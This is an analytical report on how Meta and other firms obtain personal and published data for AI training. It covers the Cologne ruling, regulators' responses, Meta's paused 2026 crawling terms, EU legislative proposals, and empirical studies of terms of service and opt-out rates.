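Meta told the DPC about its plans in March 2024. In June it told users that it would start training on adults' public posts on the 26th. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in eleven European countries, arguing that Meta should ask for consent and that users would have no way to remove their data afterwards. The DPC also had concerns, and Meta paused the plan in mid-June.

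After the Board's opinion, Meta sent the DPC a revised proposal. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what changed following its recommendations:

- clearer notices to users, and more time to respond
- a simpler objection form that works inside the apps
- filters on the training data and on the models' answers
- "de-identification", meaning the removal of details that point to a particular person
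- updated risk assessments

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on Europeans' public posts. The plan included existing posts as well as new ones, as Ísland.is, the Icelandic government's website, warned in *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data* (2025). It covered public photos, videos and comments, and people's conversations with Meta's AI assistant, but not private posts.

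The DPC did not prohibit the training, but it said it would keep monitoring Meta and required a report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked. The technology site heise overstated this when it reported that the regulator had confirmed the procedure was fine.

Shortly before the start date, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner opened urgent proceedings to try to stop Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia went to court.

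### The Cologne ruling

The consumer organisation applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne on 12 May for an emergency order against training on users' public posts. It did not challenge training on conversations with the assistant. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the order the next day, four days before the training began.

The judges found the first two steps of the test fairly easy. Meta had described a concrete product it was about to build, an assistant adapted to regional habits and languages. The consumer organisation suggested less intrusive methods, such as training on anonymised or artificial data, or only on people's chats with the assistant, but the court was not convinced any of these would work as well. The judges thought it would be inconsistent to accept legitimate interest as a ground for AI training and then set conditions nobody could meet.

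Balancing was harder, and the court treated people differently depending on when they had posted and whether the post was their own.

| Information | Could the person have expected AI training? | Why the court allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own posts from 26 June 2024 | Yes, because Meta had announced its plan | They chose to post publicly all the same |
| Users' own older posts | No | They could object or make the posts private |
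| Details about people in other users' posts | The court did not rely on this | The volume of data and Meta's safeguards made harm to any one person unlikely |

Meta had argued that users should have expected AI training on their posts. The judges replied that most people had long known nothing about AI training, and that training a generative model goes far beyond the "product improvement" users might expect. At the hearing, the Hamburg commissioner made a similar distinction between AI that improves an existing service and a separate model that anyone can use. The Cologne judges considered what users expected rather than what a contract allowed, but American users could still cite their reasoning in a dispute over X's 2023 licence.

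The posts were already public and search engines could find them, so the court did not expect people to lose jobs or friendships because Meta also used them for training. It acknowledged that a model can memorise personal details and repeat them, and that removing them later is difficult.

Another argument concerned the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from two of their services without consent. The court held that combining means linking the same person's data across services, so Meta could put fragments from Facebook and Instagram into one training set. The judges conceded that some German scholars disagree, and that the law's purpose of denying big platforms the advantage of pooled data supports the scholars' view.

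### Objections to the ruling

The court found that users could not have expected Meta to train on their older posts, but accepted that the opt-out made up for this. However, the GDPR already gives people a right to object, and the Board had said that a company can't count in its favour what the law requires anyway. Meta argues that its form goes further than the law because users don't have to give reasons. That is a real improvement, but each user still has to notice the message, understand it and act within about six weeks. Meta could instead have limited the training to posts made after its first announcement.

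The Cologne ruling is most vulnerable on sensitive data. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of information about someone's health, religion, politics or sex life. One exception covers information that people have plainly made public themselves, such as a user's post about her own depression, but not a friend's post about it. In its 2023 Meta ruling, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects a mixed set of data as a whole, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the prohibition. The Cologne judges were certain that Meta's training data would contain such items.

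The Cologne court got around the prohibition on processing sensitive information by relying on a 2019 case about search engines. In that case, the Court of Justice held that a search engine must deal with sensitive information in its results when the person concerned asks it to. The Cologne court reasoned by analogy that the prohibition applies to AI training only after the person has asked Meta to remove the information, at least where Meta wasn't looking for it. The analogy is weak. A search engine can remove a link within days of a request, but, as the court admitted, a company can't easily remove a person's information from a trained model. The person also has to know that the post exists before they can ask Meta to remove it.

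The judges read the prohibition narrowly mainly because a literal reading would make it almost impossible to train generative AI in Europe, since any large collection of text or pictures will include something sensitive. They cited the EU's AI Act, whose preamble sets out the aim of a leading role in trustworthy AI, and inferred that lawmakers could not have intended this result. The practical concern is sensible, but the judges also noted that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unchanged. Lawmakers can write an exception if they want one, and the member states have since proposed doing so.

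The 2023 ruling also cast doubt on whether "product improvement" could outweigh the interests of Facebook's users. Meta has a good answer, because that case was about tracking people across other websites and apps, which is more intrusive than reusing their public posts.

Some of these weaknesses come from the type of case. The judges had eleven days, could not refer questions to the Court of Justice, and only had to decide what was more likely than not. They said that a full trial might have to refer the issue of sensitive data to that court. As heise's *Urgent decision* explains, the judgment is final, but the parties can still bring a full case. The court's reasons are important for any company that wants to train AI on its customers' data, as Taylor Wessing (2025) said when they were published, but another company would need safeguards comparable to Meta's before it could rely on them.

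### What the objection form can do

In October 2026 a change to Meta's terms for business accounts led many artists to look for its objection form. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026), a guide on 404 Media, describes how two Instagram users found it. They opened their profile menu, went to the privacy centre and chose "object", which opened a form asking for their reasons. Meta then emailed them to say it had accepted their objections. According to heise's *Meta is allowed to use your public data*, written before the 2025 deadline, users could leave the reasons blank.

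Cole, who is based in the United States, could see the option only when she made her connection appear to come from London or Belgium, and even then Meta told her the form was not available in her region. Her article also makes the common mistake of saying that the GDPR requires explicit consent to use personal data. If the GDPR required that, Meta would have had to ask Europeans first, and they would not need a form to opt out.

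Users who objected by 26 May 2025 could keep their posts out of the training from the start. An objection made now covers only future training. Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave withdrawn data out of later training rounds, so that the information would gradually fade. This works only if Meta replaces its old models. If it releases a model for anyone to download, as it did with its Llama series, it cannot replace the copies that other people hold. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary from ztfr.eu, calls the right to object "largely theoretical" after training, because there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution.

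Users can also make their posts private. Facebook has a single setting that does this for all past posts, while Instagram users have to make their whole account private. The Cologne judges recognised that this is a lot to ask of people who use the platforms to be seen. An illustrator who finds her clients on Instagram can't hide her account, so the objection form is her only realistic option.

The objection form is least useful to people who appear in someone else's posts. If a man puts his sister's wedding photos on his public page, only he can object for that account or make the pictures private, whether or not she uses Facebook. She could ask Meta to remove her information, but only if she knew about the photos. Schools, nurseries, companies and fan pages cannot object. Meta said it would leave out children's data, but the court accepted that pictures of children posted by parents or nurseries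 could still get into the training set.

### Other courts and regulators

The Hamburg commissioner dropped the urgent proceedings within days of the Cologne ruling, preferring a common European approach. In August 2025 another German appeal court, in Schleswig, rejected a Dutch foundation's application for an emergency order. The court found that the foundation had waited too long for the matter to be urgent, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful.

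The DPC treated LinkedIn much as it had treated Meta. LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it planned to train AI on European members' data, and the DPC identified risks and made recommendations, according to its *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025).

Britain's version of the GDPR has the same legal grounds. The Information Commissioner's Office asked Meta to pause in June 2024. In September, Meta announced that it would go ahead with a simpler objection form and a longer period for using it. The regulator said that it had not approved the training and that Meta was responsible for complying with the law. The outcome was similar to Ireland's, but it came about eight months sooner, without Meta waiting for the Board's opinion.

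Brazil's data-protection authority went further, ordering Meta on 2 July 2024 to stop training on Brazilians' data at once or pay 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it continued. The authority said Meta had chosen an unsuitable legal ground, told users too little and made it too difficult to object. It was also concerned about children's pictures. It lifted the order on 30 August after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and exclude the accounts of under-18s for the time being.

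All three regulators got Meta to provide clearer notices and an easier way to refuse, but none made it ask for consent first. Only the Brazilian order forced Meta to stop, but it lasted two months, and Meta kept its opt-out default.

### The proposed EU rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital rules. It would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, stating that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI.

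The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, at first explicitly opposed the article in an April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A later draft moved the idea to a recital, an introductory passage that helps to interpret a law but creates no rule of its own. The law firm Noerr thought the move sent the wrong signal, because it considers relying on consent barely workable for AI training. In September, industry groups complained in their *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a recital did not give businesses enough certainty.

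The Council reversed itself on 21 October. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the new text, now called Article 88bis, would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest. The right to object would apply whatever ground they chose. Sensitive data could be present only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

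This would give Meta a stronger position on sensitive data than the Cologne court's analogy with search engines. It would also be stricter in one respect, because Meta would have to act on whatever it found without waiting for a request.

noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the text a "digital expropriation" and claims that it would make almost any use of personal data lawful if AI was involved, even for data people entered decades ago or people who were never customers. Cornelißen reads it differently. In her or his summary the article refers back to the existing ground, so a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights. That reading fits the wording better, but noyb is right that the safeguards the Council lists would mostly apply without the new article. Its worry about old data is also reasonable. Users' expectations were the main obstacle for Meta in Cologne, and courts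 may give them less weight once a law names AI training as something companies can do on this ground.

noyb also reported that Germany had supported the text. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report on the German site netzpolitik.org, Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. Its known complaints were mostly about other parts of the package, such as trade secrets and cookies.

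The Council's text is only a negotiating position. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two must then agree on a final version with the Commission. Until they do, Meta's training continues under the present GDPR, on a legal basis that has been tested in court only in emergency proceedings.

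## Meta's 2026 commercial terms: a clause reaching beyond the platform

Meta's AI training in Europe uses posts from Facebook and Instagram. In October 2026 the company published new terms for business accounts that would have let it go beyond those platforms and collect material from its customers' own websites. Three weeks later, after a court order in Norway and the start of a competition inquiry in Britain, Meta put the terms on hold.

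### What the clause authorised

The clause was part of Meta's Commercial Terms, which bind anyone who uses its products for business. That includes a company that runs a Facebook page or a WhatsApp channel, even if it has never bought an advertisement, as Kubicki (2026) points out in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*.

Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) reproduces the wording. Customers would authorise Meta, or anyone acting for it, to send crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) to the "domains, web pages, or URLs" associated with their products or services, and to return for updates. Meta could use "any content" it found to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products. Those products include its AI assistant and its Muse agent, according to *An Open Letter to Mark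 Zuckerberg* (2026) from News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' group.

Kubicki reports that Meta's advertising terms of August 2025 already let it crawl advertisers' websites, but the Commercial Terms then in force, dated March 2024, had no crawling clause. The 2026 terms extended crawling to every business user and added the right to train AI on the results.

The clause also covered pages "made available through your or users' use" of Meta's products, which seems to include any page a user links to. On a literal reading, a café would be authorising Meta to crawl a newspaper's website if a customer posted one of the newspaper's articles on the café's page. The café has no power to give that permission, and a newspaper without a Meta account has not agreed to Meta's terms.

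### Why robots.txt might not have helped

Many publishers use robots.txt files to keep AI crawlers out. Heer (2026) reports in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* that lawyers consulted by Nieman Lab, the Harvard journalism publication that broke the story, thought the terms could supersede those files.

A robots.txt file gives instructions to whoever visits a site. Under the clause, the site's owner would separately have given Meta permission to crawl. If the publisher then sued Meta for ignoring the file, Meta could answer that the publisher had authorised the visit. The publisher would lose more in the European Union, where copyright law allows companies to mine text and data from works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved that right. Website owners can make the reservation in machine-readable form, but a publisher that did so and accepted the terms would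 have licensed the reserved rights to Meta.

Meta replied that publishers could still block its crawlers. The News/Media Alliance objected that the terms did not commit Meta to obeying robots.txt or to using only crawlers that identify themselves. Publishers also generally have to allow Meta's advertising crawler for their advertisements to work, and the terms did not restrict what Meta could do with the pages that crawler collected.

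Technical barriers might not have kept Meta out either. The clause let Meta create "test credentials", which the letter took to mean accounts for getting past registration walls. Meta declined to tell Nieman Lab whether it would use them on paywalls. Reddit's claim against SerpApi survived because SerpApi had allegedly bypassed a barrier without permission. A publisher bound by this clause would find it hard to allege that Meta lacked permission.

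Permission would help Meta in copyright cases too. American courts have disagreed about whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, and Heer (2026), in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, suggests that the terms would protect Meta if that defence failed. The Association of American Publishers went further, arguing that by asking for permission Meta had implicitly admitted needing it. That argument has the same weakness as Pandiscia's against Twitch, because a cautious company may ask for a right it believes it already has.

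### An advertising account is not a website licence

Meta needs a content licence to display what a newspaper posts on Facebook, but it does not need to copy the newspaper's archive to host the newspaper's page. It has a reason to fetch the page an advertisement links to, for example to check that the advertised price matches the price in the shop. That justifies fetching only a few pages, and only while the advertisement runs.

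The two arrangements also differ in value. A shop that lets Meta read its product pages gets better advertisements in return. A publisher's articles are the product it sells, and AI companies pay for such material, as Google does for Reddit's posts, but Meta was offering nothing for the additional rights. News/Media Alliance cited an academic estimate that Meta already owes American publishers $1.9 billion a year for news. That figure does not include AI, so it does not show what a training licence would cost.

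Whoever runs a company's Instagram page may also have no authority to license its archive, and the company itself may not own everything in it. Newspapers and broadcasters publish agency pictures, freelance articles and other people's film under licences that may not allow AI training. Olav Nyhus, legal director of the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK, raised this problem in *Norske mediebedrifter tar Meta til retten* (Tomter and Aasen, 2026). According to News/Media Alliance, the new terms required publishers to indemnify Meta, meaning to cover its losses, if outsiders brought claims over the content. A newspaper could therefore have had to cover Meta's losses if a freelance photographer sued Meta over a picture on the newspaper's website.

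Refusing meant giving up the account for business purposes, because continued use counted as acceptance.

### The rewording and the delays

The dates below come mainly from Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October | Nieman Lab reports the clause, due to take effect on 30 October |
| 16 October | Meta removes "train" and narrows the permitted uses |
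| 22 October | News/Media Alliance asks Meta to withdraw the terms |
| 23 October | Meta moves the start to 20 November |
| 28 October | Oslo court forbids the change; Meta promises to consult the industry first |
| 30 October | UK competition authority opens an investigation |
| 5 November | Meta takes down the preview of the terms and sets no new date |

The 16 October rewording changed less than it appeared to. Meta could still crawl the same sites and use what it found to "develop, improve, research, and maintain advertising and business products". Companies develop and improve AI products by training them, so removing the mention of training did not clearly remove the permission to do it. X's older licence may likewise have allowed training without mentioning it.

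The restriction to advertising and business products was a concession on paper, because it seemed to exclude the general chatbot. But the terms did not define those products, and Meta sells businesses AI tools that write advertisements and answer customers. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Nieman Lab that the wording was "still broad enough to drive a truck through".

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said on X the same day that the update was meant to let Meta pull accurate information about products for sale on other websites. It was "not about scraping news sites", he said, according to the Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), an Associated Press report. Meta also said that its use of crawlers was not changing.

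This plausibly explains why an advertising company would want the clause, but not why Meta needed "any content", including from businesses that do not advertise, for all of its products. News/Media Alliance replied that if Meta meant only product pages, it could write that into the terms.

Heer gave Stone's post little weight compared with the legal permissions. In a contract dispute he would probably be right, since a court would start from the written terms. But the post is a public statement about what Meta does with other people's material, and the FTC could treat it as a representation under Section 5 if it proved false.

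### The Oslo injunction

Ten Norwegian media companies, including NRK, the broadcaster TV 2 and the newspaper group Schibsted, asked the Oslo District Court to stop the terms. The Associated Press reports 180 applicants, which may count everyone who supported the case. The court ruled on 28 October, the same week they applied. Its order, quoted in ABC Nyheter's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026), forbids Meta's Irish company from putting the change into effect until there is a final ruling on whether it is lawful.

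The decision was based on competition law. Norway, like the EU and Britain, forbids companies to abuse a dominant position, and all three laws list imposing unfair trading conditions as an example. Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, who chairs the publishers' association MBL, said the court had agreed that Meta is dominant in the relevant market and that the new terms are unreasonable. This is the winning side's account of a decision the court made within days, and a full trial could reach a different view.

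Dominance depends on whether customers can realistically go elsewhere. Nyhus told NRK's reporters that the broadcaster could not simply close its accounts, because it has a duty to reach the public and the media now depend on these platforms to do so. Meta could cite Fjell-Ljom, a local paper in Røros that will delete its Facebook page on 1 January 2027, as a counterexample, but one small paper's departure is weak evidence that a national broadcaster could do the same.

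In the opinion column *Metas halsgrep om norsk media løsner*, Trampe (2026) reports that Meta is complying with the order. It is hard to know how much the order influenced the wider pause, because Stone promised a consultation on the day of the ruling. A Brazilian court has since issued its own preliminary injunction, in a case that media organisations also brought.

### The British inquiry

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened its investigation on 30 October, the day the terms were originally due to start. The News Media Association, a trade body, and Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, had complained. The CMA (2026) said the terms could let Meta use content from businesses' websites for its own products, including AI features, without giving those businesses a choice.

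The CMA has to decide whether Meta is dominant in a British market and, if so, whether the terms abuse that position. It is examining the existing terms as well as the paused ones, according to its *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026), so Meta cannot end the case just by abandoning the paused terms. The CMA could also review the rights Meta already has over advertisers' websites.

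The CMA expects to gather information until January 2027. It may then close the case or send Meta a statement of objections, which sets out its provisional findings and invites a reply. In the meantime, it can impose temporary measures if needed to prevent significant damage. Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content*, notes that Meta could be fined up to 10%, which British law calculates on a company's worldwide turnover. Meta said it welcomed the chance to explain its approach.

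Britain also has newer rules that let the CMA tell the largest digital companies in advance how to behave. The CMA has not designated Meta under those rules, and its board will consider the next candidates in spring 2027. For now, the CMA has to use the older law and prove an abuse.

### What contract and competition law can do

Consumer-protection law offered the publishers little help. Meta published the terms in advance and was not breaking an earlier promise, so the FTC staff's warning about surreptitious, retroactive changes hardly applies. The EU's rules on unfair terms in consumer contracts protect private individuals. Europeans also have a right to object to Meta training on their personal data, but most of a newspaper's archive is not personal data.

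Businesses can argue that contract law does not bind them to the clause. The *Restatement*, the summary of American contract law, would exclude a standard term if the company that wrote it had reason to believe the customer would not have agreed had they known it was there. German law also disregards terms so unusual that a customer need not expect them, even in contracts between businesses. Both rules may well exclude a clause that licenses a whole website but appears in the terms for a Facebook page.

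These arguments work best for a business, such as a bakery, that never heard about the change, and are much weaker for publishers, who knew what the clause contained. News/Media Alliance told Meta in writing that its members did not consent, but a court may well find that a business that knows the terms and keeps using the service has accepted them, despite a written objection. A publisher's win on contract grounds would also apply only to that publisher.

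Competition law does not depend on whether the publishers agreed to the terms, since they complain that a dominant company left them no choice. It also let a court act before Meta had copied anything, which matters because removing an archive from a trained model is difficult. In the Photobucket case, by contrast, the plaintiffs had to argue about who had accepted the terms before any court would consider whether the plan was lawful.

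Competition law can also protect ordinary users. The 2023 ruling against Meta over targeted advertising began with action by Germany's competition authority. But publishers are better placed to use competition law. MBL's member newspapers account for about 97% of Norwegian newspaper circulation, so they could act together within days, and each had enough money at stake to go to court.

The approach is less promising in the United States. American monopoly law mainly covers conduct that shuts out rivals, and harsh terms are not usually illegal in themselves. News/Media Alliance would have to rely on its argument that Meta could use publishers' own articles to build products that compete with them. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, asked Mark Zuckerberg in a letter to withdraw the terms, but the Associated Press had found no American lawsuit by 3 November.

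### Where the terms stand

In a November notice, Meta put on hold its new Commercial Terms and its new terms for product catalogues, self-service advertising and AI-generated advertisements, but it has not withdrawn the idea. Meta says it will provide a further update after more consultation. The existing terms remain in force, so Meta can still crawl advertisers' sites under the August 2025 wording.

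The Norwegian publishers have told Meta that the next version should respect their reservations against scraping, allow journalism to be used in AI products only under a separate, voluntary and paid agreement, and not make publishers who refuse harder to find on its platforms. News/Media Alliance likewise wants any permission to crawl to be an opt-in, separate from the business account. Adobe and Etsy published revised terms within weeks of their users' protests. Meta narrowed its draft, then put it on hold, and has not said when a new version will appear.

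## How common these terms are and what users do about them

Cases like Photobucket's and Meta's are a poor guide to what most services do, because disputes reach the courts and newspapers when something has gone wrong. Several studies published in 2026 by different research groups compare what the terms of many services allow. Users' responses to these terms are harder to measure because the platforms hold most of the data.

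### What the terms usually allow

The largest of these counts is in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026), which examined the terms of 86 generative AI products. Newman and Sawicki started from a venture-capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients were following. Their assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025.

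In 73 of the 86 sets of terms (84.9%), users grant a non-exclusive licence over whatever they type or upload. Of those licences, 38 are irrevocable, 33 are perpetual, and 71% let the provider pass its rights on. The two law professors also sorted the licences by purpose.

| What the provider may use the material for | Licences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving that user only | 5 | 6.8% |
| Serving that user and others | 35 | 47.9% |
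| Any of its business activities | 22 | 30.1% |
| Anything | 10 | 13.7% |
| Depends on whether the user pays | 1 | 1.4% |

These categories do not separate training from other uses. A provider whose licence is limited to serving "that user and others" could still argue that it covers training because a better model serves everyone, much as X could under its 2023 wording. The 32 providers with the two broadest kinds of licence would hardly need that argument. Paying users sometimes get narrower terms. Luma takes every general right in copyright from users of its free service, but from subscribers it takes only the right to "use, host, and store" their material for certain purposes.

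The sample favours popular products and isn't random, so the percentages don't describe the whole market. A company may also never train on anything, even if its licence allows it to.

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, looked more closely at six chatbots from an EU consumer's position: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. They read 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025. Like earlier researchers, they reported that such services train on customers' data by default. All six companies could change their terms at any time, giving consumers 30 days to accept or leave.

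Two people answered the same 59 questions about each chatbot. Across roughly 350 answers, they disagreed 29 times, and another 57 times only one of them found anything. If researchers working from a list of questions miss or dispute that much, a customer skimming the same text is unlikely to find and understand all the terms. The team also left out documents that are not formally part of the contract, such as OpenAI's privacy policy, so it may have missed some of what the companies disclose about training.

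Romantic chatbots collect much more intimate material. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms and privacy policies of three Western services (Grok's companion Ani, Nomi and Replika) and three Chinese ones (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye). Only three of the six offered any way to refuse training. Grok had a switch, Zhumengdao's users had to contact the company, and Maoxiang allowed either.

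Zhan and colleagues argue that the companies' perpetual licences "nullify" even these opt-outs. That overstates the licences' effect in the United States, where the FTC can hold a company to a promise in its privacy policy whatever its licence permits. But they are right that the documents conflict. Grok's terms allowed sharing "for any purpose", while its privacy policy did not. They call the study preliminary, and it covers only six popular services, so it can't establish how others behave.

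*Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (Kang and McCosker, 2026) covers the terms of 13 social media platforms, including X, Reddit, LinkedIn and Instagram, collected between May and December 2025. None committed the platform to asking users about each use of their data separately. Users could refuse only by not using the platform or by closing their accounts.

Kang and McCosker read the apps' terms but not their settings, and both X and LinkedIn have a switch for AI training. Surfshark (2026), which sells privacy software and so benefits from people's worries about privacy, checked the apps themselves that May. On Snapchat, LinkedIn, X and Pinterest, training was on by default and took three to five actions to turn off. According to PPC Land (2026), Surfshark found that consent was on by default on eight of the ten most popular platforms.

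### How many people read the terms

The terms that Kang and McCosker collected run from about 2,000 words (Mastodon) to about 7,400 (TikTok and Reddit). Most would take 15 to 30 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and most require roughly a college education to understand.

According to Newman and Sawicki, a 2014 analysis of browsing records by Yannis Bakos and colleagues found that only 0.2% of users clicked through to the linked terms. The users had agreed to have their browsing tracked, but the figure is more reliable than a survey answer because it is based on what they did rather than what they said they did.

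In the best-known experiment, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network. Some 74% used a quick-join button that skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened the policy spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, for an average of 51 seconds. The terms included a clause requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment and another about sharing data, and 98% missed both. The participants had less at stake than real customers, though, and may have been more careless.

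In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that Kang and McCosker cite, 56% of American adults said they frequently click "agree" without reading privacy policies, and another 22% said they sometimes do. About a fifth said they rarely or never do, which is hard to believe given the 2014 browsing records.

All of this evidence predates the recent wave of AI clauses, and none of it tests whether people read more carefully when the terms cover AI training. People can also learn about a clause without reading it. Most of Adobe's and Etsy's customers probably heard about the new terms from the few who had read them.

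### How many people change a default

Social platforms do not usually publish how many users opt out of AI training. Websites are easier to study because their opt-outs are public. Site owners in the EU usually reserve their text and data mining rights by adding a line to robots.txt. For many sites, the company that hosts the site or supplies its software writes that file.

Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3,445,751 reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share of sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. He then matched the files to the companies that produced them.

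| Company | What the owner has to do to opt out | Sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish online-shop platform | Nothing | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, a Czech online-shop platform | Nothing | 60.3–67.0% |
| Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites | Switch on a setting | 0.32–2.09% |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Switch on a setting | 0.19% |

The Shoptet range covers its Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops. Shoptet seems to have added its opt-out to shops all at once in August or early September 2026, and about 1% of them carried a line permitting every use. Most of the rest had neither an opt-out nor a permission. It is not clear how many owners had removed the opt-out, so Shoptet's figures are a less exact measure than IdoSell's of how often owners keep a default.

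Vendors' default settings produced between 15% and 78% of all opt-outs, depending on the country. In the Czech Republic, for example, most opt-outs came from Shoptet's customers.

The owners chose these companies themselves, and a merchant who picks IdoSell may differ from a designer who picks Squarespace. Website owners are also not the same as people with Instagram accounts. But even on the figures that make the gap smallest, opt-outs were about thirty times as common at Shoptet as at Cloudflare, and differences between customers are unlikely to explain all of that. Minton said that nobody would opt in to training on Twitch, and these figures suggest that few people would opt out either.

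### Whether users leave or post less

The strongest evidence comes from Unsplash, a stock-photo site whose contributors let anyone use their pictures for free, even commercially. In August 2020 Unsplash released a dataset describing 25,000 nature photos, which companies could use to train AI. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) compared contributors whose photos were in the dataset with those whose photos were not.

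Photographers in the dataset left Unsplash at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40%. Professionals and more successful photographers reacted more strongly. People with several photos in the dataset reduced their activity almost twice as much as people with one. Their posting on Instagram did not change, so they had not simply lost interest in photography.

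Unsplash had not changed its terms. Its licence already allowed commercial use, and the dataset held information about the photos, such as keywords and colours, not the pictures themselves. The contributors had agreed to commercial use in general, and now faced a specific use of their own work. This suggests that people may react to AI training even when a licence already covers it. But Unsplash's editors had picked these photographers, who had more reason to care than someone who posts holiday snaps.

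A closer match is *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media Users Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), a master's thesis on the terms that X announced in October 2024. Liu followed 24 accounts, mostly artists, from mid-September to mid-December. The artists' combined posting surged to about 140 posts a day in early November, then fell below its earlier level once the terms took effect. Only about 20% of the users who announced that they were leaving stopped posting.

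That last figure is a reason not to take threats to leave at face value, but it is very uncertain. A fifth of any group drawn from 24 accounts is at most five people. Liu had dropped five accounts, some because their owners had deleted them or X had suspended them, so the sample may be missing people who left for good. The American presidential election of 5 November fell within the same weeks and drove many users to the rival site Bluesky, so the terms were not the only reason to leave.

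People also post less for reasons unrelated to terms. *Good Question!* (2026), a paper on online communities, summarises research showing that activity on the programming site Stack Overflow fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared, while programming communities on Reddit, where members know each other better, saw no comparable drop. Many programmers probably found it quicker to ask the chatbot. Any study of how users respond to a change in terms has to separate this effect from protest.

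Protest sometimes gets results without many people leaving, as it did at Etsy. In July 2026, PPC Land reports, Meta responded to complaints by withdrawing a feature that let anyone make AI images from public Instagram accounts' photos. The feature had been live for three days.

### Why so few people opt out

A platform can read a low opt-out rate as a sign that its users don't mind. Some evidence supports this, because the people with the most at stake do act. Unsplash's professionals cut back more than its amateurs, and in Lawenda's data, sites on a list of the most popular websites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Owners of small sites may even want AI companies to use their pages so that chatbots will mention them. Someone with nothing to sell could reasonably decide that opting out isn't worth five taps.

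The other explanation is that people don't know about the setting or can't easily use it. A Gallup Institute survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, commissioned by noyb (2025), supports this. Only 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their data, and 27% had never heard of the plan. About 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, only 21% remembered Meta telling them at all.

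noyb is campaigning against Meta and was considering a class action when it published the results, so its interpretation needs care. It estimated that 68 million people across the EU had never heard of the plan, although the survey covered only Germany, and 27% of its own total of 274 million users would be 74 million. The 7% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Saying no to an interviewer costs nothing, and some of the other 93% may not have cared enough to fill in a form.

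Even well-informed people have reasons not to opt out. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that nobody can opt out every copy of a work that other people have posted, or opt out of every AI system. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that people's options depend on the product. Someone who gives up for these reasons knows about the opt-out setting and objects to training, but would look the same as a contented user in a platform's statistics.

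The website figures are the best reason to doubt the first explanation, that users who do nothing are content. If that were right, IdoSell's merchants, who refuse training by default, and Squarespace's customers, who allow it by default, would all be content with those settings. Some may be, but most of them probably never considered the question, in which case neither rate is good evidence of what they want.

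A better test would ask people directly, with no answer selected in advance. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein did this for organ donation in 2003. In their online experiment, 42% agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. The opt-out result was therefore much closer to what people chose for themselves.

A platform could run the same experiment on AI training by randomly giving new users a switch that is on, a switch that is off, or two equal buttons. If about as many people refused with the buttons as with the switch on, the "don't mind" reading would be right. If far more refused, the low opt-out rates would mostly reflect the default. Cutting the route to the setting from five taps to one for a random half of existing users would show how much the effort matters. Researchers could then interview users to identify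 those who had given up, since click data alone can't distinguish them.

Anthropic already has some data on how many users object to AI training, because it made every existing consumer user of Claude respond to a screen with the training switch set to "On". The share who turned it off would be a minimum estimate of the share who objected. Comparing it with the share who refuse on a screen with nothing preselected would show how much of the agreement came from the default setting.
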